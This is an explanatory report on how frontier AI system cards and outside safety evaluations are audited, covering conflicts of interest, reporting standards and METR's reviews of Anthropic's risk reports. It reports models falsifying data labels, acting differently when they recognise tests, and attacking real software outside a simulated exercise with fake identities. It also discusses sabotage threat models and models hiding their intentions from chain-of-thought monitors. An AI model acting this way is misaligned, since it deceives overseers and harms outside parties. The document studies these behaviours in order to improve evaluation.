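# Auditing frontier AI system cards and outside safety evaluations: existing practice, proposed remedies and the evidence for them

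## What system cards and outside evaluators do, and where conflicts of interest arise

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document an AI developer publishes with a new model to report the model's capabilities, the developer's safety tests and the safeguards around the model. Developers here are companies that train and release frontier models (the most capable of their day), such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics including refusals of harmful requests, medical accuracy, deception, and help with hacking and biological weapons. It also has a long section on alignment (roughly, whether the model stays within what people intend). OpenAI ran most of the alignment tests itself, and a few passages summarise work by outsiders.

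A risk report goes further than a system card by arguing that the risk from the developer's models is at a stated level, such as "very low". The argument covers the company's own practices, such as how it guards its models and uses them internally, as well as the properties of individual models.

Outside evaluators are organisations other than the developer that test a model or examine the developer's safety claims. An evaluation usually means giving an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains, though some evaluations look at a company's safety procedures instead. An audit is more demanding because it checks the developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. For example, an auditor has to check whether the developer kept its own promises about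 malware, while an evaluator can simply measure how well the model writes it.

Reports define "third party" differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, applies the term in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) to outside work that confirms a developer's claims or builds confidence in them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes third parties from "second-party contractors" and treats third parties as independent because they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. By this stricter definition, much of what developers call third-party testing is contractor work, since the evaluator signs a contract with the developer and is often paid by it.

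An evaluator has a conflict of interest when some tie or dependence gives it a reason to report more favourably than the evidence warrants, even if it never acts on that reason. Little is known about how often evaluators act on such reasons. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) includes when, why and how evaluators can be swayed in its list of questions that still need research.

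### From model cards to the GPT-4 test

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the original model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) as a standard document for any trained machine-learning model. It was meant to let prospective users and regulators compare models on fairness and suitability as well as on the usual performance scores. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the card's nine headings, which cover basic facts about the model, its intended use, the data used to train and test it, measures of its performance, ethical questions and caveats. None of the nine is about whether anyone other than the developer has checked the results.

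The system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes outside testing by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, later became the separate organisation METR. OpenAI gave ARC early access to GPT-4. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and concluded from preliminary experiments that the versions it tested were ineffective at this. It could not fine-tune these versions (train them further on the task), and it did not have access to the final model. OpenAI noted that the final model had improvements, such as a longer context length, that were relevant to the earlier versions' limitations.

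METR later published a correction because readers had mistaken this for an audit. It wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and described both exercises as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that its findings would inform the decision to release, and it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

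### The main organisations

The field has since grown to a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an estimate Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, gave NPR. Eight of them are mentioned most often.

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit whose best-known measurement, the time horizon, expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete.
- Apollo Research tests models for strategic deception and sabotage.
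- Transluce is an AI research nonprofit. Its head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions under which evaluators work.
- SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what models know and can do in biology, virology above all.
- Irregular measures hacking ability. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* the model succeeded in 100% of simulated network attacks on average, against 94% for its predecessor.
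- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is the British government's testing body.
- US CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is its American counterpart, and works on methods of measurement with industry, according to NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on standards for audits. OpenAI alumni founded it, as *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports.

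### One engagement, step by step

OpenAI has described its side of the process in more detail than most, so an engagement with OpenAI is the easiest to follow.

An outside evaluation starts with an invitation from the developer, which often comes late. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another nonprofit evaluator, told NPR that outsiders commonly get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. The developer also decides what kind of help it wants. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds. Evaluators may run their own tests, experts may try the model on their own problems and fill in a survey, or reviewers may examine OpenAI's methods without repeating the work. OpenAI chose the third for its open-weight model gpt-oss because, it said, few outsiders had the infrastructure to rerun its experiments.

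OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators. They class what the evaluator produces as OpenAI's confidential information and permit research publication only if it is non-commercial, discloses nothing confidential and has OpenAI's prior written approval. Outputs of "non-public models" stay confidential, and the term includes versions and snapshots that OpenAI has not released. Evaluators mostly test checkpoints, which are versions saved during training that may differ from the one released. Read literally, the excerpts could therefore keep results from an early checkpoint confidential after the finished model is on sale. However, one excerpt lets confidentiality lapse after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so a particular evaluator may have better terms.

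Payment is part of the same negotiation. OpenAI offers every evaluator compensation, in cash or in credits for using its models, and some evaluators decline it.

The evaluator then gets access to the model. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological content filter switched off. Its staff ran question-and-answer tests and multi-step laboratory-design tasks, and three specialists with doctorates spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the models. The newer checkpoint scored 52.0% on SecureBio's 322-question virology test, better than any of the human experts who had taken it. SecureBio states in its report that it did not systematically test whether users could persuade the model to answer requests it had refused.

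The evaluator drafts its findings and sends them to the developer, but the two sides describe the developer's role differently. OpenAI says it "review[s] and approve[s]" publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. SecureBio's published principles allow developers to identify confidential business information for redaction, but not to remove results to hide unfavourable findings. Both descriptions can be true as long as the two sides agree on what is confidential.

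An outside evaluator's findings appear as a passage in the system card. Apollo's passage in the Astra card is two paragraphs long. Apollo had three days with a near-final version, and for two of them it had high-volume access and could see the model's written reasoning. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo believed the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI printed that caveat, which counts in favour of the process.

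### Five points of influence

The developer can bias the result in its own favor at five points in that sequence, intentionally or not. The example for each is invented.

Developers choose their outside evaluators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) observes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Researchers who probe models uninvited risk losing access or facing legal threats. Suppose two groups can test for hacking ability, and the developer passes over the one that published a damning report last year and invites the other. Even if the chosen group reports its findings honestly, the public gets a gentler assessment than the other group would have given, and both groups learn that a damning report can lose them future invitations.

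Payment and supplies from a developer can influence an evaluator even when they don't depend on its findings. OpenAI says that none of its payments depend on the findings, and SecureBio refuses any funding that does. These policies rule out paying for a particular result, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract. METR takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their models, but it has disclosed that this free use, together with its work on unreleased models, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", as NPR reported. For example, a nonprofit that gets a quarter of its budget as credits from one developer, with the renewal due the week it drafts its findings, might write "we found no evidence of" when the data would also support "we could not rule out".

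The developer also decides how much access and time an evaluator gets. For Astra, SecureBio agreed to five business days and received four, according to its disclosure under the AEF-1 standard. The standard's guidance is that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". In a hypothetical case, a developer provides a model for a week with its refusal training intact. The model refuses to answer half the biology questions, so the evaluator truthfully reports a score far below what an attacker who bypassed the refusals would get.

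Control of publication covers both the evaluator's own report and the summary in the system card. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI wrote that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", and OpenAI decides what meets those conditions. Suppose an evaluator submits three reassuring findings and a fourth that the model concealed a failed task. If the fourth involves an unreleased monitoring tool, the developer could classify it as confidential and publish only the other three. The card would then omit the concealment even though every sentence in it was true. SecureBio publishes its own reports alongside the developer's, partly to keep its findings from being taken out of context.

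Finally, the two organisations may share staff, equity or other business. For example, a lead tester who left the developer two years ago may still hold shares worth three times her salary while writing a report that could delay a launch investors are waiting for. Many frontier AI experts hold equity in frontier AI companies, as Miles Brundage and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). METR works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and has disclosed that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Accenture, whose staff are to work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators, already promotes Anthropic's tools to other firms under a separate business relationship. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls a blanket ban on people with past connections impractical and undesirable,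 because it would leave few competent evaluators, and puts more weight on disclosing and managing conflicts.

### Bias, lack of access and weak methods

Many wrong results have nothing to do with a conflict of interest. Bias affects an evaluator's judgement about which tests to run, how to word a finding and what to leave out. An unbiased evaluator still goes wrong if it has too little access to the model, or if its tests do not measure what they are supposed to.

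Apollo's figures show how much an evaluation's findings can depend on access alone. Astra falsified labels in 0.17% of 10,000 runs. An evaluator with time for only 100 runs, the number reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification, however honest it was (0.9983 to the power of 100, treating the runs as independent). Limited access also weakened ARC's test of GPT-4, because ARC never had the final model and so could not measure it.

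The evaluation methods can also be unreliable. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra's output expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and more days of the same tests would only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results are less reliable for systems of interacting agents than for single models.

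UK AISI is a useful comparison because a government funds it and it does not depend on OpenAI for income. Its contributions to the Astra card have much the same limitations as Apollo's. The institute warned that the model might act differently outside a simulation, that it had tested only a narrow range of behaviours, and that limited time had kept part of the analysis shallow. It also estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems worth 30.9 minutes of work without any written reasoning, but warned that this figure might be too high if the problems were in the model's training data.

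A remedy for one cause can therefore leave the others in place. Paying evaluators from a public fund removes a reason to flatter the developer but does not lengthen a four-day testing window. Twenty days with full access will help an evaluator whose tests work, but will not help much if the model can tell a test from real use. Better tests do not stop an evaluator who is worried about next year's credits from leaving out the worst result. The causes also overlap, because a developer that restricts access can get a favourable report even from an unbiased evaluator. A short window may result from a rushed launch or from the developer not wanting to find problems, and readers of the system card usually cannot tell which.

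## Standards for what a system card must report

One way to help those readers is to require developers to report the conditions of every test. A reporting standard lists the facts that a card must include, such as which version of the model the evaluator had and who paid for the work. It directly restricts only one point of influence, control of publication, by limiting what the developer can leave out. A developer that follows the standard can still choose a friendly evaluator and give it only three days, but must disclose both facts.

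### What to report about the test

The most detailed standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets out what developers should report, but only for benchmarks on chemical and biological misuse. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The group consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six categories.

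| Category | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability and threat that the test concerns; the scores that would rule a dangerous capability in or out; an example question with an answer |
| Construction and scoring | The number of questions; their format and scoring method; the origin and quality control of the grading criteria; for human graders, who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed; for a grading model, which model it was, how it graded and whether anyone compared it with other graders |
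| Elicitation (getting the model to show what it can do) | The exact version of the model; the safeguards active during the test and any adaptations; the elicitation techniques in enough detail |
| Performance | Representative statistics, such as the mean or maximum; the uncertainty and the number of runs; results under alternative conditions |
| Baseline | For a human comparison, who the people were, how they scored, how their test differed from the model's and how the testers drew out their best work; without one, the reason and some other comparison |
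| Interpretation | The overall conclusion and the evidence for it; what result would have refuted it, and whether the developer registered this in advance; predictions for the near future; the time allowed for interpreting results before release; notable disagreements |

The version of a test that a developer uses can change what the result means. In its report on the o3 model, OpenAI used a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later gave both models its recommended version, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) suggest in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. SecureBio published its recommendation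 only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored it.

The same study shows why the choice of baseline matters. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, but not with people. When Reed and his co-authors added published scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model.) Learning that the model is about as good as an expert, or better, would give most readers a quite different view of the risk than learning that it is somewhat better than the last Gemini.

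STREAM allows developers to withhold details that could help an attacker, but they should then give those details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report. This is a sensible way to handle dangerous information, although if the developer chooses the third party, it keeps some control over how its own report is checked.

None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers who ran the test, who paid for it or who approved the text. A developer could meet all of them with a test that its own staff ran. STREAM therefore addresses weak methods much more than conflicts of interest.

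### What to report about the evaluator

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, designed a standard for the circumstances of an evaluation. They drew it from 25 earlier papers and refined it after interviews with 10 experts. Throughout the card, evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions (for example, about how a test score relates to real use) and admit the limitations of the work. They should also report six things:

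- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and track record, which the card can give in anonymous form to protect individuals;
- what they evaluated and why, and what later change, such as further training, would make the findings obsolete;
- how they did it;
- what access and resources they had, including time, money, computing power, and whether the model's safeguards were on;
- how the developer or other client selected them, and how they were paid, which the standard calls "integrity";
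- whether anyone independent reviewed the work, and where readers can send corrections.

The items on access and integrity deal with the selection, payment and access problems from the previous section. The item on the evaluators' background could reveal a former employer, but a card could satisfy it without mentioning any shares the evaluators own.

In June 2025, METR published a broader list, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* METR describes it in *Featured Research* as covering areas for transparency and "specific technical questions that a frontier AI developer could answer". Because the list concerns the risk from a developer's models, it is not tied to one benchmark or outside engagement. Its purpose is closer to that of a risk report than STREAM's is.

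*What information should AI evaluators share?* is guidance from ISED, Canada's industry ministry, for evaluators of every kind, including developers that test their own models. It is part of a series by members of an international network of government AI institutes. ISED recommends that evaluators report, at a minimum, the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any potential conflict of interest. It illustrates uncertainty with a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that gets 87 right may be no better.

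ISED also says evaluators should not publish datasets with dangerous contents, methods for getting past a model's safeguards, or enough of a test for developers to train on it. The public should still get a general description of what is withheld. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more, and the developer may need the full details of a vulnerability to fix it.

ISED's list of things to withhold does not cover the evaluator's fee, the length of the test or the name of whoever approved the text. Publishing these details seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. A developer might still have commercial reasons to keep them private, and Staufer and colleagues accept that some details will be confidential.

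### How much developers and evaluators report

Published evaluation reports describe what the evaluators did in fair detail but contain very little about the terms on which they worked. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators, giving each feature 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. Only three reports scored above 0 for integrity, and those tended to describe arrangements with the people who supplied human comparison scores rather than with the evaluators.

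Outside evaluators are also to blame for this. Seven of the 20 reports came from METR, Apollo or government institutes, and all seven scored zero for integrity. One interviewee attributed such gaps to lack of time and a belief that technical detail was enough to show quality. The latest report in the sample is from February 2025, so practice may have improved since. For Astra, SecureBio disclosed the number of days agreed and the number received, which is the sort of information the sampled reports lacked.

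Reporting on methods is better but inconsistent. Reed and colleagues compared the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. Two analysts independently checked most of the benchmarks against the criteria, the whole group settled disagreements, and the companies could comment before publication. For 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report met the criterion at least partly for some benchmark. Results for individual benchmarks were much worse. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

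The developers could close much of that gap by copying each other. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for the virology test but left out the human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. But seven criteria went unmet in all three reports. No developer printed an example question, fully described its elicitation or specified what result would have refuted its conclusion. The last omission seems to me the most serious conflict-of-interest problem, because a developer that has not specified such a result in advance can decide what a score means after seeing it.

 

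All three reports came out before STREAM, so they provide a baseline and cannot show whether developers ignore the standard.

Third parties report social impacts such as bias, privacy and environmental cost in much more detail than developers do. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 developers' release reports and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties, from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result). Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

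Part of that gap comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside papers on each topic, so the sample excluded papers that didn't cover it, but a developer's report that didn't cover it scored zero. They also left out joint work with METR, Apollo and UK AISI because it covers other subjects, such as biosecurity. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the evaluators whom developers invite to test for dangerous capabilities.

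In interviews for the same study, one person at a for-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. Developers had reported those figures in earlier years, so they evidently knew how. The researchers interviewed only 10 people, but if those accounts are typical, a voluntary standard will work worst for the results developers most want to hide.

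The best evidence that a standard can change behaviour comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies each year. The 2024 index kept the previous year's 100 indicators but began asking companies to submit reports. The average score rose from 37 to 58, and companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported a lower average of just under 41 across 13 companies. The two averages are not directly comparable because the 2025 index changed many indicators and added new companies, but some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

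IBM scored 95 in the 2025 index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which readers need to know before trusting a high test score.

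*ES-Trace* (2026) scores 26 model cards on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as labour and data governance. Disclosure varied mainly between model families and little within them, which suggests that it depends largely on each developer's reporting habits. The study does not cover safety testing, but if safety reporting works the same way, persuading a developer to change its template once could improve every later card.

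### The outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's recent GPT-6 Astra card, for example, has three passages on outside tests by Apollo, UK AISI and Gray Swan, a company that tests how well models resist attacks. The table below covers only those passages and shows whether they include each of six facts that a reader would need.

| | Apollo | UK AISI | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested? | Named | Named | Named |
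| Which version? | "Near-final, representative" | Not stated | A checkpoint with safeguards on |
| How long? | Three days | Not stated | Not stated |
| What access? | High-volume access with visible reasoning, for two days | Visible reasoning; other terms not stated | Not stated |
| Who paid? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who approved the text? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

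Apollo's passage is the fullest, and on the Audit Cards scale it would score at least 1 for access but zero for integrity. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 post on external testing that some evaluators decline payment, and it is unclear from the passage whether Apollo was one of them. STREAM also requires the exact version, which "near-final" does not identify. The word "representative" may be Apollo's judgement or OpenAI's, and the whole test depends on that judgement.

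The passages do contain unfavourable results. UK AISI put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked open-source software outside the exercise, for instance by creating fake identities to get malicious code accepted. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Other models simulated all the tools, so nothing real was at risk. The institute could not yet tell whether Astra attacked because it had recognised the simulation.

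A reader still cannot use that result to check OpenAI's main claim about alignment, that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AISI passage has no figure for Sol. Apollo's passage has one for false data labels, but its comparison of evaluation awareness uses the older GPT-5.5 because Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning.

People who read only the launch summary learned even less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes seven points about Astra's safety without naming an outside evaluator or mentioning the simulated attacks. It repeats the claim that Astra is better aligned, but without the caveat now in the full card that evaluation awareness limits the results. None of the standards above covers the summary that most people will read, which seems like an oversight.

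The missing facts would take up little room. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with the dates of the assessment. In the next line it states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies had no further information redacted that was important to METR's conclusions. Two similar lines under each outside test in the Astra card would answer the question about time and part of the question about who controlled the text.

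### Missing tests and late corrections

A reporting standard does nothing about a developer that reports no safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the system card for DeepSeek's v3.2, released in December 2025, did not mention any safety testing before release. DeepSeek may have run tests and not published the results, or it may have run none. Transformer thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. But v3.2 has open weights, so anyone can download it, remove its safeguards and keep a copy. DeepSeek therefore could not have withdrawn the model if a later test had found a problem.

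The omission fits DeepSeek's earlier record. In the Audit Cards survey, its R1 report averaged 0.22 out of 2, tied with Mistral's for the lowest score in the sample. Developers can also omit only part of the process. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Google DeepMind often mentions third-party assessments without naming the assessors, so readers cannot look for conflicts of interest.

Studies of published cards tend to understate this problem. Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available because some other companies had published no report for their flagship model or too little to compare. Their results are closer to the top of the range than to the average. Since the early voluntary efforts, the EU and California have made some reporting a legal duty, which makes it harder for companies to present a failure to report as a choice of format.

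Developers can also add or correct information after people have begun to rely on a card. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026. On 9 September it expanded the limitations in the alignment section, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. OpenAI deserves credit for keeping a dated log of these changes, but customers who made decisions in the first week had the wrong health scores and a less complete account of the limitations.

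### Complete cards can still be wrong

Those health scores illustrate the main weakness of reporting standards. OpenAI describes the scoring in great detail, including a penalty of 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond a set length on one of the tests. A checklist would have rewarded that detail even though the scores were wrong.

The standards' designers acknowledge that a complete report can describe a poor evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. In the Audit Cards survey, a report could earn full marks for review by explaining that nobody had reviewed it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for bringing scattered evaluation results together, warns about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation.

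Deliberate deception is even harder to catch with a checklist. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars. A report on a manipulated test can still fully describe the number of cars, the instruments and the margin of error.

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Suppose a card states that the developer chose the evaluator without considering any others, paid it $400,000 and approved the final wording. The card would do well on integrity, but the evaluator would have the same reasons to be lenient as before. Readers would know to discount the findings, but not by how much. Filling in the forms also takes time, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge, and an evaluator with only four days has little to spare.

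They reply that false reporting is not unique to AI, and that other fields deal with it through formal scrutiny and sometimes legal action. Disclosure gives the people doing that scrutiny something to check. Nobody can accuse a developer of lying about a test's length if its card omits it, but if the card says five days and the evaluator had three, the evaluator can publicly contradict it, provided that its contract allows this.

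OpenAI disclosed that it had used the single-answer version of the virology test, which let Reed and his co-authors see why o3 and o1 had tied and compare SecureBio's later results with the original ones. Without that detail, the tie would have seemed to reflect the models rather than the version of the test.

SecureBio could make that check because it had the test and could run both models. Outsiders often have no access to either the test or the models. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a highly detailed report may not allow anyone to repeat all its results, because the developer may have used a private version of the model or private questions. Checking those results requires access to the developer's own models and records.

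## Outside reviews of a developer's own risk report

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which are the closest thing so far to an audit of a safety document. METR read Anthropic's argument that a risk was low, looked at some evidence that was not public, and gave an opinion on whether the argument held up. It mostly did not run new tests.

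This partly addresses access and control of publication, two of the five points of influence. Anthropic still chose the reviewer and kept some control over what METR could publish.

### The first review and its procedure

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the fullest account of the procedure. It reviews *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Anthropic's own staff (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models carried a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for duties that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, might later impose.

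The report considered nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model hiding flaws in Anthropic's code or poisoning the training data of its successors. It relied on three general claims about Claude Opus 4: that it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft and its proposed cuts for publication. It also shared an internal review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier alignment tests and the evidence it had used to rule out a higher level of autonomy. Anthropic and METR discussed the material in a shared chat channel.

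METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that it expected the argument to depend on. For example, Anthropic had to say whether anyone had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability, and whether it knew of any reason the model's written reasoning might look more innocent than it was. METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it managed only one interview before publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's, but one interview is a weak check on a whole company.

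The checklist did lead to one important correction. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. A model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out of its reasoning while still acting on them, and people who monitor the model by reading that reasoning would then miss them. Anthropic revised parts of the report and later discussed the issue in the system card for a different model, Haiku 4.5.

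METR also examined what Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the cuts balanced commercial interests against the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's own disagreements with the report. It found the cuts small and mostly reasonable, and confirmed that the public version marked each of them in place. Without such marks, readers can't tell whether a developer has removed something from a passage that looks complete. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of the redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap over an earlier model. The evidence was an estimate of "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms, which METR could not directly verify.

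METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main reservation was that Anthropic's tests might miss any harmful habits Opus 4 had picked up and could act on without reasoning about them in words. The model might also recognise a test without writing that it had. METR considered both unlikely to matter much for a model with such limited abilities.

Anthropic made many changes in response. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. Anthropic read the review before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement, and did not modify it.

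### A narrower review for OpenAI

OpenAI has used METR in a similar role, but only to review OpenAI's methods. METR's *Updates* records a summary, published on 23 October 2025, of METR's recommendations for the Preparedness experiments on gpt-oss and of OpenAI's follow-up. Preparedness is OpenAI's programme for assessing catastrophic risks, and gpt-oss is an open-weight model. Few outsiders could have rerun the experiments.

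A methodology review can improve an experiment while the developer still has time to change it. In the Anthropic case, METR instead judged a finished argument, from the experiments to the conclusion that the risk was very low. The gpt-oss review covered only one set of experiments, so it was not an outside opinion on OpenAI's overall risk. Its public summary also came out more than two months after the model. The delay is a drawback for open weights because OpenAI could not have recalled the copies if readers of the summary had found a serious flaw.

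### March 2026: weak parts in an acceptable argument

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again rated the risk very low but not negligible. For its review, METR (2026) received a version with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. It also saw a draft internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR agreed with the conclusion but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough to detect misbehaviour. Opus 4.6 might have behaved better because it recognised the tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more of the same kind.

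Part of METR's confidence in its conclusion came from evidence outside the report. By then the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability, and METR wrote that it would have been less confident without that track record.

METR published two versions of this review, one of the report dated 11 February and one of a revised draft that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update its public report along the lines of the March draft. It advised people to read its review of the February version because that was the report it originally received.

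### May 2026: right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR's May review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, is the most critical of the three up to that point and best shows what this kind of scrutiny can do. It covers one section of a broader report from February 2026. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field was very low. A model that could do research by itself might speed up dangerous work, including the building of more powerful AI, beyond people's ability to control it.

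Anthropic argued roughly that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research because it could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic treated models' abilities in AI research, the field it understood best, as an early sign of what they could do in other fields. It therefore concluded that the risk from automated research in general was low.

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become so easy that they no longer showed differences between models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

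METR found several problems with the survey. One was that the lowest available answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. All 16 could have put the chance at an alarming 40%, and Anthropic would still have seen only a unanimous "unlikely" on that question.

The wording may also have pushed people towards low answers. The survey stated that it was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level at which Anthropic's policy calls for stronger safeguards. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted whether staff could judge this at all, because its own randomised trials had made it sceptical of what people say about AI's effect on their work.

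Five of the 16 respondents initially chose an answer above the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not those who had given reassuring answers. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Even so, following up only with people who gave higher answers tends to lower the result, because anyone who underestimated the model gets no chance to reconsider.

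Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It emerged in correspondence with METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and said that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR called this a significant issue in its original review. In fact, fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer.

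One answer out of 16 would not have changed the overall result much. But outside review is meant to catch errors like this one, which happened to favour Anthropic's conclusion and which readers of the public report had no way to discover.

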